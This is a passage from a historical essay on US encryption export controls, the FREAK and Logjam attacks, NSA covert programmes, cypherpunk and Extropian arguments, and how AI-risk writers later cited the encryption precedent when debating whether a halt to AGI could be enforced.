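Factoring a number that long was difficult in the 1990s. By 2015, according to the publisher Feisty Duck, it took only hours and cost as little as $100. Some servers also kept the same "temporary" key for a very long time, so an attacker could break it once and use the result on many connections.

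On 3 March, the day of the announcement, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 26.3 percent of all HTTPS servers accepted export RSA. Among servers whose certificates browsers trusted, the share was 36.7 percent, and a week later it had dropped to 6.5 percent. Among servers at the million most visited domains, it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent. On 10 March the sites still at risk included those of the US Senate and of MIT, which had once owned the RSA patent. An attacker also needed a victim with a vulnerable browser, but many browsers were vulnerable, including Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome on Android phones.

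Logjam followed two months later and attacked Diffie and Hellman's method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. In a toy version, Alice and Bob openly agree on the prime 13 and the number 2. Alice picks the secret number 5, raises 2 to the fifth power, divides by 13 and sends Bob the remainder, 6. Bob does the same with his secret number, 4, and sends Alice 3. She raises his 3 to the fifth power, and he raises her 6 to the fourth. When they divide by 13, both get their shared key, the remainder 9. An eavesdropper who sees the 6 has to work out which power of 2 leaves that remainder.

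Breaking a connection is very hard when the prime is large, but most of the work depends only on the prime and can be reused across connections. After spending a week on each of two common 512-bit primes, the researchers could break a single connection that used either one in about 70 seconds. About 92 percent of the popular sites that accepted the export version used at least one of these primes. The server signed its numbers but not the name of the method it had chosen, so a browser could not tell that an attacker had switched the connection to the weak version. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4 percent of HTTPS sites were vulnerable.

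These figures count servers open to attack, and nobody knows how many people lost anything. Software makers share the blame, since they could have removed the export methods at any time after 2000. David Adrian, one of the researchers who tracked FREAK, later told the news site Threatpost that fixing both flaws only required changing ciphers and that about 1 percent of servers still accepted export Diffie-Hellman. A later attack, DROWN, used 40-bit export ciphers in an obsolete version of SSL and threatened a third of HTTPS servers. Adrian expected more trouble from it because owners first had to find the old software. Officials had chosen the export key lengths so that the NSA could break them and most others could not. As computers improved, others could break them too, but the weak methods stayed in use.

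### Lost sales

Companies complained more about lost business than about security. According to Jarvis and Martin, the Software Publishers Association argued in June 1993 that the United States had already lost its lead in the encryption market because of the controls. The association represented more than a thousand companies, many of which would benefit if the controls were lifted.

In 1998, the Economic Strategy Institute forecast losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, or $7 billion to $19 billion a year. The low annual figure is more than four times Amazon's 1999 revenue. Nobody could check the forecast against events, because the government lifted most of the limits less than two years into the period.

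In 1998, the committee that advised the president on encryption exports reported that American companies were arranging for foreign suppliers to add strong encryption to American programs for customers abroad. The American companies kept most of the sale but lost the encryption part. The committee gave no total for the lost business, but it named German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms that had gained skills and customers because of American policy.

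Estimates of lost sales are an imperfect guide to how much the controls delayed the use of strong encryption. When a bank bought Swiss encryption because it could not buy American, an American firm lost a sale but the bank was no less secure. The law did delay strong encryption for a family that used a weak browser because nobody offered a better one, even though no foreign competitor gained. The more sales went to foreign firms, the less delay the controls achieved for the revenue American firms lost. Few of the foreign products that the association counted in 1993 were mass-market programs, so American firms probably lost mostly business customers to foreign competitors, and the delay probably affected mostly ordinary customers.

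### The "sins of the 90s"

Whittaker thinks the campaign against the controls did greater harm, because its effect was "to trade privacy for encryption". In 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as a way to pay for online services and put no limits on the data companies could collect about their users. Two years later it agreed to lift most export controls. Companies quickly adopted SSL to protect payments, but large email providers did not build in anything like PGP, which would have kept the providers from reading users' messages. In Whittaker's view, online commerce and large corporate databases could not have grown as they did without the freedom to use strong encryption. She blames campaigners for treating government as the only threat and trusting the market with everything else.

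On the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein asks how keeping the controls could have prevented any of this. Amazon's revenue rose about a hundredfold, from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, when nearly all SSL connections were weakly encrypted. Credit agencies and marketing firms were already compiling files on millions of people in the 1960s. Facebook reached half a billion users without encrypting its connections. Online businesses also survived many other security problems, some cheaper to exploit than a 512-bit key. He also rejects her account of the campaigners, noting that his lawyers' first brief in 1995 warned about high-tech criminals as well as the state.

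Bernstein has the better argument about causes. Commerce and corporate surveillance both grew quickly under the controls, so neither needed the controls to be lifted in order to grow. But his Facebook example supports a more modest version of Whittaker's complaint. The right to use strong encryption did not give companies a reason to protect users from the companies themselves, and many failed to do so for years.

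Their dispute also affects estimates of the economic harm the controls did. If online shopping could grow a hundredfold with weak encryption, the export limits held back internet commerce far less than the industry feared, even if encryption firms lost sales.

### Access by other means

A company that can read its users' messages can also hand them to a government. SSL protects data only on its way to the company, so an agency that gets the data from the company need not break any encryption. PRISM, one of the programmes Snowden revealed, dated from 2007 and collected email, chats and files from large American internet firms. According to an NSA document that Jarvis and Martin cite, it was the source of more than 77,000 intelligence reports. Journalists reported that the agency had direct access to the companies' systems, but Google and Apple denied taking part.

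Another programme, BULLRUN, attacked encryption itself. The NSA used supercomputers to break encryption, and it worked with technology companies and tried to influence international standards so that products would contain weaknesses it could exploit. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that programs use to make keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. Researchers noticed the weakness in 2007, and in 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had put it there. The company RSA made the method the default in one of its products, allegedly after the agency paid it $10 million.

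The NSA may also have used mathematics to break encryption. The researchers who discovered Logjam estimated that hardware costing about $13 million could do the preparatory work for attacking encryption based on one 1024-bit prime in a year. Companies use virtual private networks to connect their offices securely, and about two-thirds of those sampled were set to prefer the same prime. The researchers thought that leaked descriptions of the NSA's methods fitted such an attack, but they could not prove that the agency had carried one out.

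Jarvis and Martin suggest the NSA may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. Whittaker suspects officials gave up the controls because they expected to get the data from companies, though she admits she has no hard proof. She dates BULLRUN to 2000, just after the White House's decision, but Jarvis and Martin say its starting date is unknown. The usual evidence for 2000 is a 2010 presentation by GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, which mentions an effort lasting "the past decade".

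Bernstein also objects to treating 2000 as the beginning of the NSA's covert methods. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and the NSA helped to rig the machines. Even earlier, telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams. Losing the export controls therefore did not give the agency the idea of using covert methods.

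The GCHQ presentation suggests that losing the controls hurt the agencies. It says they could now exploit vast amounts of encrypted internet data that they had previously thrown away. If so, much of the encryption that spread after 2000 kept them out for years. They had regained some access by about 2010, though a presentation praising a secret programme may exaggerate its success.

The controls therefore preserved the agencies' easy access to ordinary web traffic during the 1990s and delayed its loss by perhaps five years. How the agencies used that time is less clear. The NSA was certainly not idle, since Bernstein calculates that it had at least $1.6 billion to spend on equipment in 1996 alone. Baker told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that the harm from unbreakable mass-market encryption was only beginning to appear. If he is right, the harm the NSA feared in 1992 took almost thirty years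 to arrive, and the export limits can explain at most the first eight years of that delay.

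## From the cypherpunks to the debate over Bill Joy's essay, 1988 to 2001

The belief that governments cannot control encryption is older than the events people now cite as proof. Tim May, a former Intel physicist, wrote it down in mid-1988, three years before Zimmermann released PGP and more than eleven years before the government lifted most export limits. May later helped found the cypherpunks, who entered the fight over exports already sure of the result. Some of them also mixed with people who wrote about nanotechnology and intelligent machines. Yet when that circle debated in 2000 whether anyone could ban such technologies, its best-known members relied mainly on an argument about competition and said little about encryption.

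### Two manifestos

May handed out *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992) at two conferences in 1988, read it aloud at the cypherpunks' founding meeting in September 1992 and posted it to their mailing list that November. It predicts that people would soon talk and trade over networks without learning one another's legal names, and that governments would lose much of their power to tax and regulate. May wrote that faster computers would make this "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable" within ten years. He conceded that many of the state's objections would be valid, since criminals would use the same networks to sell stolen secrets and even arrange murders. He expected the state to try to "slow or halt" the spread and wrote that it would not halt it, but he did not say whether the state could slow it.

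Eric Hughes, another founder, stated two parts of the futility claim in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, which he dated 9 March 1993. He wrote that software "can't be destroyed" and that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. He also wrote that laws against cryptography reach only as far as a nation's border "and the arm of its violence", which implies that they cannot stop authors beyond that reach. He was sure that cryptography would spread worldwide but, like May, did not discuss whether laws might delay it.

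Hughes also argued that privacy would become widespread only if people agreed to use the tools together, because one person's privacy depends on the cooperation of others. This soon became a problem for PGP, which few people used.

### Gilmore and the Merkle paper

Writers usually credit the third founder, John Gilmore, with the slogan "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Quote Investigator's *The Net Interprets Censorship As Damage and Routes Around It* (2021) traces it to a book Howard Rheingold published in September 1993. In an exchange preserved in *The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it* (2021), Rheingold said Gilmore later denied being the source, but Gilmore claims the remark on his own website.

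Gilmore says that "the Net" in his slogan originally meant Usenet, the discussion system that had carried PGP abroad. If machine A passes each new Usenet message to machines B and C, and both pass it on to D, then B's owner can delete messages on some subject and D will still receive them from C. The internet's own routing gives less protection because, as Gilmore explains, it sends data around a machine that has shut down, but not around one that keeps running and filters out selected material. *Censorship and Global Cyberculture* cites the scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, who described numerous cases of successful online censorship. Gilmore now includes people in "the Net", because users copy material that someone threatens to destroy. On that reading, the slogan depends on enough people choosing to make copies.

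Gilmore himself had copied a paper by Ralph Merkle in this way in 1989. Merkle was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and by then he worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. His drafts in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels* (Merkle, 2002) go back to 1974, two years before Diffie and Hellman published, and he was one of the two students who stood beside Hellman on stage in 1977.

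On 13 July, Gilmore (1989) told Usenet readers in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that Xerox would not let Merkle submit the paper to a journal. He said the NSA bought a lot from a division of Xerox and had threatened to take its business away. Gilmore had a copy that Xerox had circulated without conditions, and he offered to mail a printed copy to anyone who sent $10. He reasoned that a paper anyone could buy counted as published and was therefore exempt from the export rules. About twenty minutes later, he put the whole text on Usenet.

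The paper mattered because it moved encryption from chips into ordinary programs. DES suited special hardware, and Merkle reported that software versions often ran 50 to 100 times slower than the methods software firms had devised themselves. His cipher Khufu splits a message into 64-bit blocks and each block into two halves. It uses eight bits of one half to pick an entry from a secret table of 256, combines that entry with the other half, shifts the first half's bits, swaps the halves and repeats, normally at least 16 times. A Sun computer of the time could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second with his methods. Officials could license the makers of encryption chips but had no similar control over everyone who owned a computer.

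The post reached more than 8,000 sites, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989), a *New York Times* report. Xerox executives told the newspaper that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that the company not publish it, but that Xerox had made its own business decision. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review. Xerox had little reason to invent an objection from an agency it did business with, so the NSA probably did object. The evidence for a threat is weaker, because it comes from Gilmore, who heard about it from others, and Xerox denied it.

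Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox did not sue him. Merkle refused to comment but wrote to the Usenet sites that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. After the press coverage, another user posted Merkle's *A Software Encryption Function* (1989) again. A single reviewer defeated Xerox's decision by passing on a copy, which supports the claim that nobody can recall copies. The episode gives less support to the claim about authors, since Merkle had gone along with his employer.

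### What a crackdown would take

May and his friends predicted that the state could not stop encryption, and they openly hoped it would not. *The Cyphernomicon* (May, 1994), a long guide for the roughly 500 people on the cypherpunks' mailing list, includes his joke that when you want to "smash the State", everything looks like a hammer. May also noted there that most members were libertarians or leaned that way.

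In a post of 29 November 1993, which a website later collected with his manifesto, May (1993) offered several reasons to believe the prediction that did not depend on sharing the hope. Lawyers and priests would hold legally protected conversations by computer. A compressed file looks like an encrypted one from the outside. People can hide a message inside another file, where the police may never find it. Online role-playing games would become marketplaces, and officials could not monitor them all.

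May also described what a successful crackdown would require: a ban on unapproved encryption, inspection of all data packets on demand, strict control of communications across borders, and heavy penalties for merely conspiring to use strong encryption. He thought a "Soviet-style crackdown" was "not in the cards". This was largely a judgement about American politics, and it may well have been right. But the United States never tried anything close to such a crackdown, so the government's retreat in 2000 shows that a mild control on exports was no longer worth keeping, but not what the measures on May's list would have achieved.

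May explained why the government would lose, but he told his readers that they still had to fight it with ridicule, lawsuits and rival products. Fighting makes sense if the result is uncertain or if it affects how soon victory comes, and he admitted that the government might crack down first. His image of the genie and the bottle has the same ambiguity. In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* he wrote that technology had already let the genie out, but elsewhere he listed among the cypherpunks' tasks making encryption tools common enough that nobody could put it back. In 1994 May was proud to have foreseen anonymous email relays and other systems that the cypherpunks had "helped to make happen", so he had partly been forecasting his own group's work.

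May's larger forecasts were mostly wrong. The ten years in his manifesto ended in 1998, when the export controls were still in force and most secure web connections used weak keys. In an interview archived by Elon University, he said that in the long term encryption "nukes tax collection" and that "Encryption always wins." Governments still collect taxes, although strong encryption is now widespread.

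### The Extropians list

Two weeks before his post on the crackdown, May had written to the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped technology would free people from ageing, scarcity and other human limits. A newcomer, Greg Downing, had asked what members should do about government intervention, since they all seemed to dislike it. May answered that strong encryption would make the state decline, perhaps abruptly. He attached his manifesto and told readers how to join the cypherpunks' list. Other members were discussing a floating colony called Oceania as a way to escape the state. May thought encryption was far more promising, because ordinary people might use it to avoid tax but would never volunteer to work on a barge.

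The two groups had similar politics. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes most Extropians as radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He thinks the movement was distinctive because it combined these politics with extreme optimism about technology. Several other people took part in both groups, including Hal Finney, who had worked on PGP, and Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who each designed a form of digital money. Merkle turned from cryptography to nanotechnology and became an adviser to the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had founded.

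These links show that ideas could pass easily between the groups, but not how many members the groups shared. May warned the Extropians that not all cypherpunks were libertarians. Some wanted only privacy, and others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

Many Extropians expected a "Singularity", a point at which technological progress would escape human control. May objected that nothing in the world rises to infinity, and preferred to speak of a "phase change", like a liquid turning to gas. But he had learned from Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularized the term "Singularity". May (1996) named Vinge's story *True Names* among the ideas that had led him to write the manifesto.

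### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) for a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and argued that no ban could prevent it.

*Deep Dive*, a later commentary that applies the paper to present-day AI, quotes the main passage. According to that passage, even if every government understood the danger and was deadly afraid of it, each advance in automation would still give an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever had it. A country that outlawed the work would therefore only ensure that somebody else got there first.

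Vinge reached this conclusion before the government's defeat over encryption, so he could not have drawn it from that defeat. The 40-bit export arrangement was eight months old, and the White House would announce the Clipper chip about two weeks later. His argument also does not depend on software being easy to copy, and could apply to battleships.

Hughes and Vinge also expected different people to defeat a ban. Hughes expected citizens to get round the law of a state that wanted to stop a technology. Vinge thought the states themselves would want the technology and fear that a rival would get it. A government worried about copying would try to act before the first release, while one worried about rivals would seek an agreement that each side could check. Vinge gave a reason why such an agreement would be hard to reach, but rival states have agreed to limit weapons that each of them wanted.

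Vinge called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, but he thought people could make the result less harmful because "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions."

### Joy's case for relinquishment

In April 2000, three months after the new export rule took effect, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups build weapons of mass destruction from knowledge alone. He saw only one realistic answer, which was for people to give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous and to limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment.

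Joy agreed with the cypherpunks that ideas cannot be recalled once they spread. He wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, do not need to be mined or refined, and that "they can be freely copied. Once they are out, they are out." The cypherpunks had concluded from this that control was hopeless, but Joy concluded that it had to come before there was anything to copy.

Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Treaties followed, on biological weapons in 1972 and on chemical ones in 1993. In his account, the Americans realised that these weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then duplicate them easily. This partly answers Vinge. If rivals can easily copy an invention, the country that develops it first spares them much of the effort, and may be safer not developing it at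 all.

Joy called verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". He argued that the difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. This was fairly easy with nuclear weapons in 1945, because their civilian and military uses were reasonably separate and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics have no such separation, and companies everywhere would be pursuing them for profit.

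Joy therefore thought that a ban would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and at physical sites. Companies would have to open their work to inspectors, and would probably accept this only if they got new legal protection for their trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would need an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report violations even if doing so harmed them personally. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. May had treated inspection of network traffic as the mark of a police state. Joy did not say how his online inspections would work, but he thought protection from extinction could justify some intrusion.

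Biological weapons are a weaker precedent for verification than Joy made them sound. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The case supports his point that a leading country can decide to stop, but gives little reason to think that country could catch a rival that had not stopped. Joy also did not say who would carry out the inspections or which projects the inspectors would have to stop. When he spoke at a symposium on intelligent machines that April, an attendee's account on Slashdot, *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, found him compelling but unclear about what form the restraint would take.

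### The replies to Joy

The Extropians were hostile to Joy's essay. In June a member of their mailing list recalled in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) that they had raked Joy "over the coals", and was disappointed that most of the 85 reader replies *Wired* printed were broadly favourable. The writer predicted that every interest group hoping to coerce others would now call for relinquishment. This is an objection to giving anyone the power to ban research, and it would hold even if bans worked perfectly. Max More, the philosopher who led the movement, also opposed relinquishment.

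Merkle spoke at the same symposium as Joy. He wanted research into whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders before anyone decided to give it up. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle said he was not sure. According to another attendee, about half the audience raised their hands for attack and a third for defence, but more than two-thirds agreed with Merkle that the question needed more study.

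In an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he argued more generally that a relinquishment that was not completely effective would be "not effective at all", because it would remove only the most responsible developers. If 99.99 percent of people complied, the remaining 0.01 percent would build the technology.

This argument is persuasive if a tiny minority can finish the work alone and one success is enough to cause disaster. PGP met the first condition, but a technology that needs large factories or thousands of specialists does not. The 0.01 percent who ignored a ban on such a technology would lose their suppliers and most of the published research they depended on, and might need decades longer. Merkle's "not at all" does not allow for that delay. Still, he identified a real danger in a partial ban, that the people who would have built defences may be the ones who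 obey it.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. But in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), published that October, he argued that giving up whole fields would push them underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. He saw nanotechnology as the inevitable result of a trend towards smaller components across all of industry. Countless projects with different aims were contributing to it, so he thought no government could single it out and stop it. He also argued that any country that tried to give up technological progress would ruin its economy.

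Kurzweil wrote that work would continue underground "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but a ban would still hinder it in other ways. If nanotechnology grew out of countless industrial projects, a ban that ended most of them would also remove most of the progress that secret developers could build on. His point about monopoly is stronger because it requires only that some of the work continue.

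He accepted some restrictions. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He also praised Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", in which a self-copying machine would have to fetch instructions from a secure central server to copy itself. In *Wired* he had written that such limits would "give us more time" to develop defences. He therefore believed, contrary to the futility claim, that controls could delay a danger.

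But Merkle's own argument also counts against these safeguards, because the 0.01 percent could ignore a guideline or build machines that needed no server. Kurzweil relied on regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance and technical defences to deal with that 0.01 percent. Vinge liked Kurzweil's idea of choosing how finely to draw the limits, but doubted any ban that officials could enforce only by using the forbidden technology themselves.

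Kurzweil wrote nine months after the government had lifted most of its controls on encryption. *Promise and Peril* doesn't mention this, though it was an obvious place to do so if he thought the change proved that bans on software fail. His only reference to encryption is to proposals for a "trap door" that would let the police read protected messages. He listed them with Carnivore, the FBI's system for monitoring email, as examples of how hard it is to balance privacy against protection from dangerous technology. The precedent he took from software was computer viruses, which people had not managed to ban but had kept from destroying the networks. He estimated that antivirus defences had kept the damage to much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people got from computers and communication links.

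## How AI risk writers used the encryption precedent, 2001 to 2014

In 2012, twelve years after the United States lifted most of its limits on encryption, commenters on LessWrong, a website where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, cited the precedent in an argument about halting AGI, but only in a sentence or two. Other readers used the same history to argue that a government can slow a technology down. A longer argument against a ban, which two AI researchers published that year, relied on competition between countries and the difficulty of detecting secret work.

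### The 2012 discussion

The discussion grew out of Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticised a non-profit that worked on AI risk. The non-profit's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, responded in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He argued that anyone who did not try to build safe AI would almost certainly get unsafe AI, and he invited questions.

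One reader asked why people should not simply try to prevent AGI for the foreseeable future. The reader thought ten thousand years of delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of a final catastrophe by even 1 percent. Humanity could use the time to improve surveillance, restrict dangerous information, coordinate globally and explore space. The reader also asked whether people thought such a delay was impossible and, if so, where anyone had argued this in detail.

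Another reader replied with a link to an argument they found "quite persuasive" and added two examples. Environmentalists had not succeeded in restricting carbon emissions, and the US government "eventually gave up its attempts to restrict cryptography". To support the second example, the reader quoted the passage on the NSA from Bruce Schneier's essay about bird flu research.

That passage only weakly supports the claim that controls are futile, because Schneier also wrote in it that the controls had worked for a time. The person who quoted it was interested in the eventual outcome, but the years before it matter more to someone proposing a delay.

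The first reader did not make this objection and conceded that "cryptography proved impossible to control". To this reader, restricting some kinds of AI while the rest of computing advanced seemed just as far-fetched. The reader presented this as a summary of the linked argument, which was probably a passage from Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that somebody had copied to LessWrong. The passage fits the summary's main point, that governments cannot easily restrict one technology without affecting related ones, but it does not mention encryption. If it was the linked text, the reader had mixed it up with the Schneier quotation, and both mentions of encryption in this exchange come from Schneier's essay.

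The reader gave up on narrow controls and suggested that governments could deliberately slow whole sectors, such as computing and biotechnology, or even the entire economy. The reader argued that this was possible because a worldwide slowdown was already happening. Someone objected that most governments were doing their best to end the slowdown, so a party that wanted to prolong it would need immense political power. The reader answered that many politicians only claimed to want growth, and that a small party openly opposed to it might tip the balance.

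This proposal would not require anyone to tell dangerous software from harmless software, but it would do enormous harm. It might also fail, since computing had kept advancing while economies stagnated, as the same reader admitted elsewhere in the discussion.

### "A few computers"

Answering a similar question, Muehlhauser thought a ban on AI research would be much harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear weapons. He wrote that AI research requires "a few computers", while a bomb needs rare and expensive material that can be made only with rare heavy equipment. Governments can track both the material and the equipment to some degree.

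He gave two more reasons. First, it is hard to tell whether the code on a computer is dangerous. Even a monitor installed on every computer would work only if its designers knew what dangerous AI looked like, and they could hardly know that before anyone had built some. Second, the military, political and financial rewards of AGI would be huge, so a worldwide ban would face constant pressure. He did not mention encryption.

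When the first reader pressed him, Muehlhauser accepted that holding back computer hardware "should delay the arrival of AGI", because programmers with more computing power can get away with less efficient methods. He doubted that anyone could hold it back for long, because slightly better hardware always brings slightly more profit or military strength, and a country that slowed its own progress would soon fall behind. He concluded that a lasting halt would need something like a world government, which he did not expect within the next century unless AGI gave somebody the power to create one.

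Another participant argued that stopping progress in hardware would not require a world government, because chip factories are expensive to protect against attack and an alliance the size of NATO could do it alone. The first reader also quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that a world government might not be the only stable arrangement that could permanently block progress, and that progress had stood still or gone backwards in many places for long periods. Bostrom was describing a disaster to avoid, but his remark still counts against the idea that technology always advances whatever people do.

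Muehlhauser's position was therefore milder than his remark about a few computers suggests. He thought a ban on AI research could not be enforced, but he did not claim that controls could never delay it.

### Goertzel and Pitt on a ban

Ben Goertzel, who had written about the Extropians' politics, and Joel Pitt were building OpenCog, an open-source AGI system. They had a stake in the question because a ban would have ended their project. One of their nine recommendations was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

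They considered two times when a ban might be imposed. One was after an "AGI Sputnik," their name for an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI was close. They argued that AGI's value would by then be too obvious for every country to stop. Some might, but others would press on and gain an advantage while diplomats negotiated. Inspectors would also have little to look for, because a secret AGI project might have none of the physical effects that let other countries detect a nuclear test from far away.

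Goertzel and Pitt's main objection to acting earlier, before the danger was obvious, was that nobody could say what to ban. A search engine that understands ordinary language is useful and harmless, but it may also be a step towards AGI. They asked how intelligent a call-centre program or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before the law forbade it. About a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to design tests of progress towards AGI at a workshop, but reached no definite conclusion.

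Enforcement would be difficult too. If the government banned AI-based trading, a programmer at a hedge fund could quietly replace the approved code with a better learning program. If it limited how intelligent video game characters could be, hackers would release illegal versions with smarter ones.

Goertzel and Pitt's most original point is the problem of defining general intelligence, which shows one way in which encryption was easier to control. Officials could set a somewhat arbitrary limit of 40 bits and check whether a product met it. Goertzel and Pitt knew of no comparable number for general intelligence. But a regulator would not necessarily have to measure intelligence, just as the export rules did not measure how much a product harmed American spies. The regulator could limit something easier to count that was related to the danger.

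Some of their examples are less convincing. They found it hard to imagine the government forcing people to give up Google for the simpler search engines of 1997, but a halt could leave existing products alone and forbid only more advanced ones.

Goertzel and Pitt also conceded that an international ban would slow AGI development "somewhat" even if countries systematically broke it, because the work would move from cooperating nations to "rogue nations". They feared that whoever finished first would then care less about ethics, which is a reason to think that such a ban would be dangerous even if it delayed AGI. Ralph Merkle and Ray Kurzweil had made nearly the same objection to Bill Joy.

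Another part of their paper makes the danger from small groups look less serious. To defend open development, they pointed out that terrorists make little use of public knowledge about many dangerous technologies, because few of them can turn it into working systems. If that is true, publishing knowledge about AGI does not by itself put AGI within everyone's reach, and a ban that drove away most skilled engineers would make it harder for small groups to build. The point offers little reassurance about a hostile government, which can employ its own engineers.

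### Regulation and its supporters

Some in the field thought governments could act. Goertzel and Pitt named the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as a careful advocate of regulation. They worried that regulation would push AGI work underground or into the few countries with looser rules, but they posed this as a question.

Hibbard asked the Singularity Institute how anyone would enforce design rules for AI except through governments. The institute's leading thinker insisted that AI must follow strict design rules to avoid disaster, but had expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard hoped that scientists would advise politicians through bodies such as the US National Academies, and that open-source designs would reassure the public and encourage countries to cooperate.

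His question is a good one because it applies to any plan for safe AI. One group building a safe system doesn't stop a careless group from building an unsafe one. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy call this a frequently forgotten point and write that any proposal needs some way to ensure that nearly all AGIs are either safe or unable to do much harm.

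Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed the field's proposals, including regulating AGI research and giving it up. They listed regulation among the most promising medium-term approaches, alongside confining AGIs and building systems that only answer questions. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, so the belief that controls were pointless was not the settled view even within the organisation that Hibbard had criticised.

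The first reader in the LessWrong discussion had also found a paper by the sociologist James Hughes, who compared control of dangerous research to control of nuclear weapons. Hughes saw the obstacles as political. He admitted that no existing institution could prevent determined research of any kind, but he expected strong ones within a couple of decades. He thought they might regulate for safety and prevent military use, but would get no support if they tried to deny new technologies to developing countries.

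John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, worried more about bad regulation than about ineffective regulation, a worry that makes sense only if regulation can slow a technology down. He thought fears that machines would escape human control, or that armies would use them as weapons, might lead to new laws. He wanted better forecasts of new technologies so that such fears would be less likely to "smother beneficial innovations", and he suggested that the government might offer prizes and other support.

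Some enthusiasts announced that they would not obey. The magazine The New Atlantis quoted the futurist Michael Anissimov as saying, "If one country shuts us down, we go to another country." Eric Hughes had made a similar point about encryption in 1993. Anissimov was partly stating what his own side intended to do, but he also assumed that the builders could take everything they needed with them.

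### Encryption as an example of successful delay

Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they struggled to find a case of a rich country slowing a vaguely defined, profitable and widely used technology because of speculative long-term risks. They considered nuclear power but thought it too different, because it belonged to one industry, its risks were immediate and everyone knew what the restrictions covered.

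When Goertzel and Pitt's passage appeared on LessWrong, a reader suggested a better example: "The government restrictions on cryptography is surely the nearest example within IT." The reader added that governments also restrict copying and inventing, presumably through copyright and patents. Here the export controls were evidence that a government can hold back software, the reverse of the usual lesson. The example is fair, given how long most web browsers had to use weak encryption, but it does not fully meet Goertzel and Pitt's challenge. Encryption was easy to define, and the risk was not speculative, because officials feared losing intelligence they were already collecting.

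In another LessWrong discussion, someone wrote that the government had tried to delay the public's access to cryptography so that it could benefit from the technology itself. The writer wondered whether officials were doing the same with machine intelligence, perhaps through secrecy orders or intellectual property law, but offered no evidence. Somebody who asked for a history of the earlier efforts was told to read James Bamford's books on the NSA.

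These two comments and the two in the 2012 exchange differ on what the encryption controls proved. Two of the four treated the government's retreat as proof that it could not control the technology. The other two were about what the government had done, or tried to do, before it retreated. All four were short, and none of the writers worked out how long the controls had delayed anything.

### The argument step by step

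The case for thinking that nobody can enforce a halt to AGI can be put together from these texts as follows:

1. A single AGI project may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a halt must stop nearly everyone who could complete one.
2. AGI will be a program that a few people can write and run on computers that are cheap and easy to obtain. (This is the assumption on which most of the argument depends.)
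3. Inspectors cannot tell work on such a program from ordinary computing.
4. Some governments, companies or individuals will want AGI enough to ignore a ban.
5. The United States tried to restrict encryption, which is also software that a few people can write, and had to give up.
6. Therefore nobody can enforce a halt to AGI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey supports the first step. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known writer, for the idea that an AI able to edit itself might become more intelligent very quickly, leaving other people little time to respond. Muehlhauser gave versions of the next three steps, and the reader who quoted Schneier gave the fifth.

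The conclusion follows from the first four steps without the fifth. The encryption example is for people who doubt that a government could fail in this way. It illustrates the point only if the second step is true, because AGI resembles PGP only if a few people can make it with ordinary equipment.

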